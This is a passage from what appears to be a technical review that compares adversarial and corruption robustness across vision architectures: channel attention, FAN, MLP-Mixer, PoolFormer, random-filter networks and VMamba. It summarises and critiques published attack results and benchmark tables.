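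This is only a correlation, because Paul and Chen used existing models that also differ in size, layout and training. They did not test any network with and without attention while keeping the rest the same, and they acknowledge that the training differed from that of the ViT in the same table. Model size seems to matter too. A gather-excite ResNet with 8 million parameters scored 2.5% and 25.0%, almost the same as the plain ResNet-50. An EfficientNetV2 with a global attention module beat ViT-S/16 on both test sets with fewer parameters (7.4% and 32.7%, against 6.4% and 26.1%), so the scores don't simply increase with the amount of attention.

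Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, made a more direct comparison under attack by training ResNet-50 with and without CBAM, a module that rescales first the channels and then the positions. *CBAM* (2018) reports that the module improves clean accuracy on ImageNet in several CNNs. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, it reduced robustness on two datasets and increased it on a third. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), it reduced accuracy from 13.6% to 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.4% to 17.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but raised it from 13.4% to 19.3% on CIFAR-100.

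Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention helps when there are more classes, but the CIFAR-100 result may come from a weak attack. Five steps of PGD fooled the CBAM network on 87.4% of images when the attack was run on that network, and on 84.6% when it was run on the plain ResNet-50 and the images were transferred. Full access to the network should give an attacker a much larger advantage, so CBAM may have been masking the gradient. When the attack images came from VGG-16, another CNN, the error rates with and without CBAM were almost equal (71.5% and 71.7%).

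Results after adversarial training also conflict. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, added SE to a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 32.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.8%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), however, reports that the ordinary SE module reduces adversarial robustness, and proposes adding a skip connection around it.

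Peng and colleagues think the reduction ratio, r, explains the disagreement. They used r = 4, while the earlier work used r = 16 and tested on CIFAR-10. When they varied r in another network, robustness fell as r rose, and with r above 32 the network was less robust than without SE. A high ratio compresses information about all channels into very few numbers, so the module may estimate the channels' importance poorly.

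AutoAttack results on ImageNet support SE less strongly. For the *EasyRobust* benchmark, Mao and colleagues adversarially trained ResNets with and without SE and attacked them at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 with SE | 66.7 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.5 | 41.0 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-101 with SE | 71.1 | 37.2 | 52.3 |

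SE improved clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy in both networks. The 1.3-point loss for ResNet-50 could be chance, since the comparison used 5,000 attacked images and one training run per network, but the 3.9-point loss for ResNet-101 is less likely to be. A different reduction ratio might reverse the result. A different attack might too, because Peng and colleagues tested SE on its own only with PGD, which could have overstated SE's benefit.

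### FANs under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested FANs only on corruptions and shifts in the data. *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?* (Medewar and Kavitkar, 2023) appears to be the only published study of direct attacks on them. It compared six FANs with DeiT-S on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, using FGSM, PGD and two related iterative attacks, BIM and MIM. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM adds momentum. The table gives the percentage of initially correct predictions that each attack made wrong. For PGD and BIM, it uses the last of the study's four settings, labelled step 10.

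| Network | Parameters (millions) | FGSM | MIM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 | 38.3 | 91.6 | 96.8 | 76.8 |
| FAN-T | 7 | 46.7 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 84.1 |
| FAN-S | 28 | 36.9 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 81.4 |
| FAN-B | 54 | 31.9 | 81.3 | 89.4 | 72.6 |
| FAN-T hybrid | 7 | 45.1 | 93.2 | 98.1 | 88.8 |
| FAN-S hybrid | 26 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| FAN-B hybrid | 50 | 36.2 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 81.4 |

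Medewar and Kavitkar conclude that FANs are less vulnerable than traditional vision transformers, but their results don't support this for networks of similar size. FAN-S did 2.5 points better than DeiT-S under PGD but 4.6 points worse under BIM. Its advantages under FGSM and MIM are small enough to be chance, because only about 800 images were attacked per network. FAN-B is the only FAN that beat DeiT-S under every attack, but it has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-S.

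The study doesn't state the perturbation budget, and readers can't work it out from the distances it lists. For DeiT-S under FGSM, it lists an l2 distance of 0.59 and an l-infinity distance of 2.01. The l2 distance combines the changes to all pixels, so it can't be smaller than the l-infinity distance, which is the largest single change. The baseline also has an unusually high clean accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary DeiT-S.

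Medewar and Kavitkar also prepared 100 adversarial images on DeiT-S and tested them on the FANs. With FGSM, 56% of the images fooled FAN-S, and with MIM all of them did. Medewar and Kavitkar treat the lower FGSM rate as evidence that FANs are more robust. But attacks usually work best on the network they were made on, so a fair test would also involve preparing images on a FAN and trying them on DeiT-S.

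There seem to be no AutoAttack results for FANs, with or without adversarial training. *EasyRobust* includes FAN as a method for handling distribution shift, but its AutoAttack benchmark doesn't include it. FANs' large gains on corruptions aren't evidence that they are more robust than DeiT under a strong attack, though they could be.

### Missing input channels

Another kind of shift removes part of the input. In *Channel Vision Transformers*, Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos (2023) trained networks to identify which of 160 treatments cells had received, using microscope images with eight input channels instead of the usual red, green and blue. They then tested the networks with some channels missing. Their proposed design, ChannelViT, makes a separate token for each channel of each patch.

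The table also includes networks trained with random subsets of the channels. FAN normally creates its tokens with convolutions, so Bao and colleagues also tested a version with a ViT's linear patch embedding.

| Network | All 8 channels | 7 channels | All 8, trained on subsets | 7, trained on subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 52.1 | 5.9 | 56.9 | 49.4 |
| FAN-S, convolutional embedding | 65.1 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
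| FAN-S, linear embedding | 65.4 | 3.6 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| ChannelViT-S | 66.2 | 41.0 | 68.1 | 61.0 |

With all eight input channels, FAN was 13 points more accurate than ViT. When one input channel was missing, FAN's accuracy fell to 1.2%, close to the 0.6% expected from guessing. Bao and colleagues suggest that FAN relies on correlations between its internal channels, which break down when part of the input is missing.

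ViT and ResNet-50 also failed in this test, at 5.9% and 2.4%, so channel attention can't be the only cause. Training on subsets made ViT robust to a missing channel but left FAN far behind. FAN's convolutional embedding accounts for part of that gap, since replacing it raised accuracy with all eight channels from 3.5% to 20.3%. The remaining gap is consistent with Bao and colleagues' explanation, though they did not test a FAN without its channel attention.

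## MLP-Mixer: replacing attention with fixed mixing weights

Unlike channel attention, whose weights depend on the image, MLP-Mixer fills the token-mixing slot of the MetaFormer block with a small feed-forward network that has the same weights for every image. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design to show that good accuracy requires neither convolution nor attention. Because the model keeps most of the rest of ViT, comparing the two is close to ablating self-attention as a whole.

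### The two mixing steps

Let X be a table with one row for each of the S patches and one column for each of the C channels. A Mixer layer processes the columns first and then the rows:

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\text{LN}(X)_{*,i}\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,C$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\text{LN}(U)_{j,*}\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,S$$

Here σ is the GELU function. A column holds one channel's values at all the patches, so the first line mixes tokens. In Mixer-B/16, W₁ expands the 196 values to 384 and W₂ reduces them back to 196. All 768 channels use the same two matrices. The second line is the usual channel mixing.

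Mixer keeps ViT's patches, linear patch embedding, layer normalisation and residual connections, and any patch can still influence any other within one layer. It drops queries, keys and softmax, and therefore the logit path. It needs no positional embedding because W₁ has separate weights for each position, and it averages the tokens at the end instead of using a class token. Token mixing uses about 150,000 weights per layer, compared with 2.4 million for attention in ViT-B, so Mixer-B/16 has 59 million parameters and ViT-B has 86 million. Trained on ImageNet-1k alone, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% accuracy, about 3 points below ViT-B/16. Their training losses were similar, so Mixer overfitted more.

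The matrices are fixed, but GELU makes their combined effect depend slightly on the image. If a column x changes by a small δx after normalisation, the output of the token-mixing MLP changes by

$$W_2\,D\,W_1\,\delta x, \qquad D = \text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 x)\big)$$

where D contains GELU's slopes, which always lie between about −0.13 and 1.13. The MLP can therefore lengthen a change by at most 1.13 times the product of the largest singular values of W₁ and W₂. Dot-product attention has no such global bound.

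### ResMLP and gMLP

*ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) simplifies token mixing to a single linear layer, so the mixing weights are the same for every image. It also replaces layer normalisation with a learned scale and shift for each channel (see the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, 2021).

gMLP, from *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021), restores some dependence on the image through multiplication. Its spatial gating unit splits each token's features into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and computes

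$$\text{SGU}(Z) = Z_1 \odot \big(W\,\text{LN}(Z_2) + b\big)$$

W is a fixed matrix that mixes tokens. The influence of token k on token j is proportional to W_jk times token j's own values in Z₁, so it depends on the receiving token's content but not the sending token's. Unlike with softmax attention, an attacker who controls one patch therefore can't increase that patch's weight in the other tokens within the layer. Spatial gating is still used, for example in *VeloxNet* (2026), a small image classifier for embedded devices.

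### White-box attacks

Mixer resisted large adversarial patches better than transformers did, but those tests did not show how it handles an attack on the whole image. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested this on released models. Its two Mixers were trained only on ImageNet-1k. It also tested versions of the ViTs and ResNets pretrained on more data. The ViTs used ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, and the ResNets used a much larger set of photographs with hashtags.

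The images came from a 2017 NeurIPS attack competition, and the attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets from 0.1/255 to 3/255. The table covers the models trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Success rates are percentages. The last two columns give retention under PGD, calculated from the other columns.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD success, 0.1/255 | PGD success, 0.3/255 | PGD success, 1/255 | FGSM success, 1/255 | Retention, 0.1/255 | Retention, 0.3/255 |
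|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 37.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 97.1 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 29.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 42.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 61.6 | 73.6 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 64.4 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 99.5 | 89.4 | 69.0 | 14.7 |

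The success rate counts every image the network misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. Without an attack, ViT-B/16 misclassified 14.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 7.0%, so the raw rates overstate ResNet-50's robustness relative to ViT-B/16.

Benz and colleagues report that ViTs and Mixers can be less robust than CNNs at the smallest budget, and give Mixer-L/16 as an example. PGD at 0.1/255 had a higher success rate on Mixer-L/16 (41.1%) than on ResNet-50 (35.8%). But that rate includes the 20% of images that Mixer-L/16 misclassified before the attack, and Mixer-L/16 kept a larger share of its clean accuracy than ResNet-50 did.

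At 0.3/255, Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 both retained more than twice as much accuracy as ResNet-50, with Mixer slightly ahead of ViT. Mixer also led in the larger pair, by 12 points. At 1/255, PGD succeeded on more than 96% of images for all three smaller networks, leaving little to compare. A budget of 0.3/255 is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round the perturbation away. The networks therefore differ in how close typical images lie to a decision boundary, but none has useful protection against the attack.

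FGSM greatly exaggerates Mixer's advantage. At a perturbation size of 1/255, Mixer-B/16 classified 30.7% of images correctly under FGSM, compared with 16.6% for ViT-B/16. Under PGD, the figures were 3.8% and 3.2%.

Benz and colleagues also ran two attacks that look for the shortest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that changes the label. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the average length was 0.408 for ViT-B/16, 0.375 for Mixer-B/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50. With DeepFool, the averages were 0.308, 0.339 and 0.287 in the same order, so Mixer took a larger perturbation to fool than ViT. DeepFool gives the better estimate here because it found shorter perturbations for all three networks. Carlini–Wagner is normally the stronger attack and may have needed more steps.

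Smaller Mixers are just as fragile. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) tested Mixers with 2, 4 and 8 blocks on CIFAR-10. PGD at 1/255 reduced their accuracy from 77–79% to 36–41%, and at 4/255 it was below 1%. The number of blocks made little difference, so repeating the mixing step didn't noticeably amplify the attack. Replacing the linear layers with a nonlinear version designed to resist outliers raised the 8-block network's accuracy at 4/255 from 0.7% to 32.7%. Its accuracy was still 20.6% at 8/255. Such a slow decline can be a sign of masked gradients, and these results come from PGD alone.

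### What this implies about attention

Mixer-B/16 has no self-attention, yet it has the same advantage over ResNet-50 under PGD as ViT-B/16, so the advantage doesn't require self-attention. The cause could be something that ViT and Mixer share and ResNet-50 lacks, such as the patch embedding, layer normalisation, a single token grid or heavier augmentation during training.

Attention may still affect robustness, because the two models differ in other ways. Mixer averages its tokens, while ViT normally uses a class token, and replacing the class token with an average raised DeiT-Ti's PGD retention from 8.6% to 16.6%. This difference alone could explain why Mixer-B/16's retention was 5.5 points higher than ViT-B/16's, and could hide a benefit from attention. Mixer-B/16 is also nearly a third smaller, and the models were trained separately. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that other factors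 are almost impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) removed the difference in training by giving ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 the same optimiser, 100 epochs and light augmentation. Its score counts an image only if the network withstands every one of several attacks. The score appears to be a share of the initially correct images, since one network's score is higher than its clean accuracy. With the smallest attack budgets (0.5/255 for the l-infinity attacks), ViT scored 22.3% and Mixer 19.9%. ViT was slightly ahead this time, but the gap is too small to be convincing with one training run per network. An identical recipe may also favour one network over the other. Clean accuracy was only 66.7% for ViT and 62.6% for Mixer, far below what both reach with heavier augmentation.

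Tang and colleagues found that one training choice, label smoothing, could matter more than this. Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less certain labels, and it raised Mixer-B/16's score under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. It can also mask gradients, so confirming the gain would require AutoAttack.

Benz and colleagues suggest that CNNs are less robust because they recognise a feature wherever it appears in the image. They trained three tiny networks on just two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The shortest perturbation that fooled the CNN had a length of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. The perturbation for the CNN had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had mainly a single stripe in the centre. If this explanation is right, patch-based networks benefit from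 being less shift-invariant, with or without attention. Mao and colleagues, however, explained the effect of average pooling by saying that translation invariance improves robustness, and an experiment with two training images can't settle which explanation is right.

Filtering fine detail out of the test images reduced the Mixers' accuracy faster than the ViTs' over part of the range of filter strengths, and overall the Mixers behaved more like CNNs. Mixer thus seems to depend on fine detail more than ViT does, yet it was no easier to fool with PGD, so reliance on fine detail can't fully explain the differences in robustness.

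### Attacks without access to the network

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, and gradually moves a misclassified image towards the original. On 100 images, its perturbations had an average length of 3.98 for ViT-B, 1.97 for Mixer-B and 1.74 for ResNet-50. The ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the Mixer was not, so the large gap between them may not come from attention. The attack also found perturbations much longer than necessary. For ViT-L it needed a length of 7.4, while Carlini–Wagner fooled the same network with 0.46. The Boundary Attack therefore measures how hard it is to find an adversarial example using labels alone, more than how close the nearest one is to the original image.

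Another query attack, Bandits, reversed the ranking. It fooled ViT-B on 91% of images, ResNet-50 on 94% and Mixer-B on 41%. But it fooled Mixer-L on 87%, so fixed mixing weights can't explain Mixer-B's resistance.

Attackers can also prepare images on one network and use them on another. The table gives Benz and colleagues' error rates for this kind of transfer and their results for universal perturbations, which are discussed below. The ViT is again the version with extra pretraining.

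| Perturbation | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| Individual, 16/255, made on ViT-B/16 | 100 | 48.8 | 31.7 |
| Individual, 16/255, made on Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 | 100 | 32.0 |
| Individual, 16/255, made on ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Universal, 10/255, made on ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 37.2 |
| Universal, 10/255, made on Mixer-B/16 | 16.6 | 98.6 | 30.6 |
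| Universal, 10/255, made on ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

Individual perturbations made on ViT-B raised Mixer-B's error by 35 points and ResNet-50's by 25. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) also found that attacks made on transformers fool MLP models more often than they fool CNNs, and attributes this to the feed-forward layers that transformers and MLP models share. Their shared patch grid could explain this equally well. Perturbations made on Mixer-B, however, raised the error of both ViT-B and ResNet-50 by 25 points.

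But transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 50 steps of PGD on Mixer-B/16 with the same budget, and tested only images that all the networks classified correctly. The attacked images fooled ResMLP-36 18.5% of the time, ViT-B/16 9.6% and ResNet-50 2.6%. Randomly masking part of each Mixer layer's input while generating the attack raised these rates to 33.7%, 11.1% and 14.6%. Much of the apparent protection against transfer therefore came from attacks fitting the source network too closely.

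### One perturbation for every image

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern δ that an attacker can add to any image. The attacker looks for one that fools the network on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

where f(x + δ) is the predicted label. With access to the network, Benz and colleagues reached error rates of 85% to 99% on all the architectures at 10/255. The surprise was in transfer. Perturbations made on ViTs and ResNets gave the two Mixers error rates of 95.3% to 96.0%, whichever network the attacker had used. The same ResNet-50 perturbation gave ViT-B an error rate of only 12.2%, barely above its 9.3% without an attack.

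Benz and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. They observe that universal perturbations made on Mixers and ViTs show a tiled pattern that follows the patches, and that the Mixer perturbations vary more abruptly from pixel to pixel.

Mixer's fixed weights may explain why one perturbation can work on almost all images. The patch embedding is linear, so a universal perturbation shifts the tokens of every image by the same amounts. Attention then spreads these shifts differently in each image, whereas Mixer spreads them in nearly the same way every time. But this mainly explains why a pattern designed for Mixer would succeed, not why one designed for ResNet-50, without using Mixer's weights, should work almost as well.

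The transfer result is also hard to reconcile with the results of the individual attacks. Mixer-B's error rate was 28.4% when Benz and colleagues used ResNet-50 to tailor a perturbation to each image, with a budget of 16/255, but 95.4% with a single pattern from the same network and a smaller budget. Mixer may be unusually sensitive to strong repeated patterns of any kind, or the test may have had a fault, such as incorrect scaling of the Mixers' input. Testing an arbitrary pattern of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that attention protects against universal perturbations.

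### Corrupted images

Benz and colleagues measured an mCE of 67.4 for Mixer-B/16 and 76.7 for ResNet-50, which have almost the same clean accuracy. Training could account for most of this gap, because Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer with heavy augmentation, and Zhou and colleagues measured an mCE of 69.7 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's recipe. DeiT-S does better than Mixer with far fewer parameters and no pretraining on extra data.

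With the same light training recipe from Tang and colleagues, the gap between attention and fixed mixing nearly disappeared. ViT-B/16 scored 30.0% on ImageNet-C, or 45% of its clean accuracy, and Mixer-B/16 scored 26.6%, or 43%. ResNet-50 did better than both, at 41.4%. Adding AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, raised Mixer's score to 40.3%, a gain four times as large as the original gap between Mixer and ViT.

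Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, concluded that Mixers are no more robust than CNNs. Mixer-B and ResNet-50 both had an error rate of 65.5%, averaged over two of the five severity levels. However, their Mixer-B had a clean accuracy of 72.5%, about 4 points below the published figure, so they may have prepared its input incorrectly. They also measured shape bias, which is how often a network goes by shape when an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Mixer-B had a higher shape bias than the smallest Swin (36.9% versus 25.2%), but Swin had a much lower error on corrupted images (50.7%), so a preference for shape doesn't ensure robustness to corruptions.

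Later MLP designs closed the gap with DeiT-S. *CycleMLP* (2021) introduces a network whose layers mix tokens along short stretches of rows and columns with fixed weights, and which shrinks its grid in stages. It compares the network with others on ImageNet-C:

| Network | Token mixing | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 76.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | Two-layer MLP across all tokens | 78.8 |
| ResMLP-12 | One linear layer across all tokens | 66.0 |
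| CycleMLP-S | Fixed weights along rows and columns | 53.7 |
| DeiT-S | Self-attention | 54.6 |

Mixer's score here is 11 points worse than the one Benz and colleagues measured for Mixer-B/16, probably because the network version or image preparation was different. gMLP-S scored between ResMLP-12 and DeiT-S on both impulse noise (52.5) and reduced contrast (43.6).

CycleMLP-S matched DeiT-S without input-dependent mixing weights, using training settings mostly taken from DeiT and Swin. It has about 50 million parameters, more than twice as many as DeiT-S, so attention may achieve the same robustness with a smaller network. But the 25-point gap between CycleMLP-S and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses attention, is larger than any gap between MLP-Mixer and DeiT-S in these tests.

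*MLP Architectures for Vision-and-Language Modeling* (2021) replaced attention with fixed-weight MLPs in the layers that combine images with text, and tested the models on harder sets of questions about images. The MLPs trailed transformers by no more on these questions than on the ordinary ones, although the tests did not include universal perturbations.

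## Pooling, random filters and state space models as token mixers

MLP-Mixer's mixing weights don't depend on the image, but as in attention, they are learned and let every patch reach every other within one layer. Other attention-free mixers vary these properties as well.

| Mixer | Example | Learned mixing weights | Reach in one block | Weights depend on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | PoolFormer | No | 3 by 3 tokens | No |
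| Depthwise convolution | ConvFormer | Yes | 7 by 7 tokens | No |
| Frozen random filters | Modified ResNets and ConvMixer | No | 3 by 3 or 8 by 8 positions | No |
| Frozen random matrix | RandFormer | No | Whole image | No |
| Selective scan | VMamba, Vision Mamba | Yes | Whole image | Yes |
| Self-attention | DeiT | Yes | Whole image | Yes |

### Pooling

In PoolFormer, which Yu and colleagues built to test the MetaFormer template, the mixer computes this for the token in row i and column j:

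$$T'_{ij} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} T_{i+p,\,j+q} \;-\; T_{ij}$$

The mixer subtracts the token because the block's residual connection adds it back. Without normalisation, the two would cancel, and this half of the block would replace each token with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In practice, normalisation and a learned scale for each channel make the cancellation inexact.

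A plain average of nine tokens can't enlarge a perturbation, and it reduces independent noise by a factor of three. But an attacker can choose perturbations that don't cancel, as with the averages in squeeze-and-excitation, and the learned channel mixing can still amplify them. The next section includes PoolFormer's results after adversarial training.

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, introduced IdentityFormer, which has no token mixer in its blocks. Its largest version still reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, compared with 82.6% for a PoolFormer of the same size. It reached this accuracy because the layers that shrink its grid between stages are convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens. A version that keeps a single grid throughout, as DeiT-S does, reached only 68.2%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. In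 staged networks like these, convolutions therefore do part of the token mixing, whatever mixer the blocks use.

RandFormer mixes tokens in its last two stages with a random matrix that stays fixed during training, and its largest version reached 81.4% accuracy. The code draws the matrix entries between 0 and 1 and applies softmax to each row. With 196 tokens, every weight lies between about 0.3% and 0.8%, so the mixing is close to averaging the whole image.

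### Convolution with and without attention

The follow-up also includes a nearly direct test of adding attention, though only on corrupted and shifted data. ConvFormer uses a learned 7 by 7 depthwise convolution in all four stages. CAFormer has the same layout but replaces this convolution with ordinary self-attention in the last two stages, where the grids are 14 by 14 and 7 by 7. Both networks average their tokens at the end, so a class token can't explain any difference between them.

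| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 83.0 | 25.3 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 83.6 | 33.5 | 48.7 | 47.4 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 84.1 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 84.5 | 40.9 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 84.5 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 85.2 | 45.6 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
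| ConvFormer-B36 | 100 | 84.8 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 85.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 | 42.6 |

At every size, attention added about 8 points on ImageNet-A and lowered the mCE by 2.4 to 4.3. The effect on ImageNet-R was smaller, ranging from 0 to 2.8 points.

Clean accuracy rose too, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and small differences in clean accuracy go with large differences on ImageNet-A. CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-M36 have the same clean accuracy, 84.5%. Between these two, the lead of CAFormer-S36, which uses attention, shrinks to 3.3 points on ImageNet-A, 0.7 on ImageNet-R and 1.8 in mCE, although it is the smaller network. ImageNet-A is also slightly unfair to CNNs such as ConvFormer.

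Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer with AdamW but CAFormer with LAMB, because CAFormer lost some accuracy with AdamW at the large batch size they wanted. Part of the gap between the networks could come from that choice. The gap also appeared with pretraining on ImageNet-21k, where CAFormer, the network with attention, scored 4.8 to 9.9 points higher on ImageNet-A and had an mCE 2.5 to 3.2 lower.

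Fine-tuning the ImageNet-1k networks on 384-pixel images widened the mCE gap to between 4.9 and 6.7. ConvFormer's mCE got worse at three of the four model sizes, while CAFormer's improved at three of the four. A 7 by 7 filter covers a smaller share of a larger grid, whereas attention still covers all of it, so reach may matter more here than content-dependent weights. Attention has both properties, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

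CAFormer-S18 also has about the same mCE as FAN-S (47.4 against 47.7) at a similar size, without using channel attention. FAN-S does better on ImageNet-R and worse on ImageNet-A.

### Random filters

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) froze the spatial filters of ResNets and ConvMixer at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. ConvMixer has a single grid of tokens, which it mixes by depthwise convolution.

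An ordinary ResNet convolution mixes positions and channels in one step, so each one is first split into two layers. The first is a depthwise convolution that applies nine random 3 by 3 filters to every input channel, and the second combines the results at each position. With 64 channels in and out, the first layer has 64 × 9 × 9 = 5,184 weights and the second has 64 × 9 × 64 = 36,864. The original convolution also has 36,864 weights, so a network that trains only the second layer of each pair has as many trainable weights as before.

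These networks were only slightly less accurate than fully trained ones on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the gap closed as the networks got wider. Training the filters and freezing the channel mixing worked far worse. The random filters had to differ from one another. Accuracy dropped when every channel used the same nine filters, dropped further with averaging filters, and collapsed with filters that did no mixing. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that varied filters together cover most spatial frequencies, from which channel mixing can select the useful ones.

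On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, ResNets with frozen filters were clearly more robust to FGSM and two-step PGD than fully trained ResNets, even though their clean accuracy was slightly lower. In ConvMixer, smoothing the random filters to remove their high frequencies increased accuracy under the strongest attack by over 25% in relative terms, without reducing clean accuracy. Yet trained ConvMixer filters are already smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't make a network robust. Cazenavette and colleagues suspect that trained filters are less robust because they pick up statistical shortcuts.

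Cazenavette and colleagues used very weak attacks, stopping at two steps because longer attacks were too strong for a good comparison. This suggests that frozen filters offer little real protection. The advantage also disappeared when they trained the networks on FGSM images. If trained filters are fragile because standard training fits them to shortcuts, adversarial training may remove the problem by making those shortcuts useless.

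The result suggests that learned spatial weights may themselves add some vulnerability under standard training, which is another possible explanation for differences between mixers. None of these networks contains attention, but freezing the query and key matrices of a DeiT would test whether the same holds there.

### How selective scanning works

A state space model passes information along a sequence in a running memory instead of comparing tokens in pairs. For one channel, the memory h and the output y at token t are:

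$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$$\bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar B_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\big(e^{\Delta_t A} - I\big)\,\Delta_t B_t$$

A controls how the memory fades, B controls what enters it, and C controls what is read from it. The step size Δ sets how much the memory changes at each token. In early models such as S4, all four are fixed after training. The later model Mamba keeps only A fixed and computes B, C and Δ from the current token. This is called selection because what the model keeps in memory then depends on the input.

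Writing out the recursion gives a weighted sum, as in attention:

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t} \big(C_t\,\bar A_t \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j\big)\,x_j$$

The factor in brackets is the weight of token j. C_t comes from the receiving token, like a query, and B_j comes from the sending token, like a key. The product of Ā terms shrinks the weights of distant tokens. There is no softmax, so the weights need not sum to one.

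If the memory is a single number and A = −1, then Ā = e^(−Δ) and B̄ = (1 − e^(−Δ))B. A token with Δ = 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old memory, while one with Δ = 3 keeps about 5% and replaces the rest with its own content. An attacker who can raise one token's Δ can therefore erase the memory of earlier tokens, much as a high logit lets one token take most of the attention weight.

An image has no natural reading order, so Vision Mamba, which keeps a layout like ViT's, scans the patches both forwards and backwards. VMamba shrinks its grid in stages, as Swin does, and scans along four paths, by rows and by columns in both directions. Each patch comes before any other patch in exactly two of the four paths, so it can influence every other patch, but tokens in between can weaken or erase its contribution.

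### VMamba under attack

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) tested VMamba after standard training on ImageNet-1k. It used the same budget and PGD settings as Mao and colleagues, with ε = 1/255 and five steps. The last column shows results for PGD without the part of the gradient that passes through Δ.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD without Δ's gradient |
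|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.8 | 7.3 | – |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 48.6 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 45.9 | 18.3 | – |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 53.4 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 49.8 | 21.6 | – |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 23.2 |

Under ordinary PGD, VMamba scores 12 to 21 points higher than Swin. VMamba-T does slightly better than RVT-S, which scored 26.2% in tests by Mao and colleagues.

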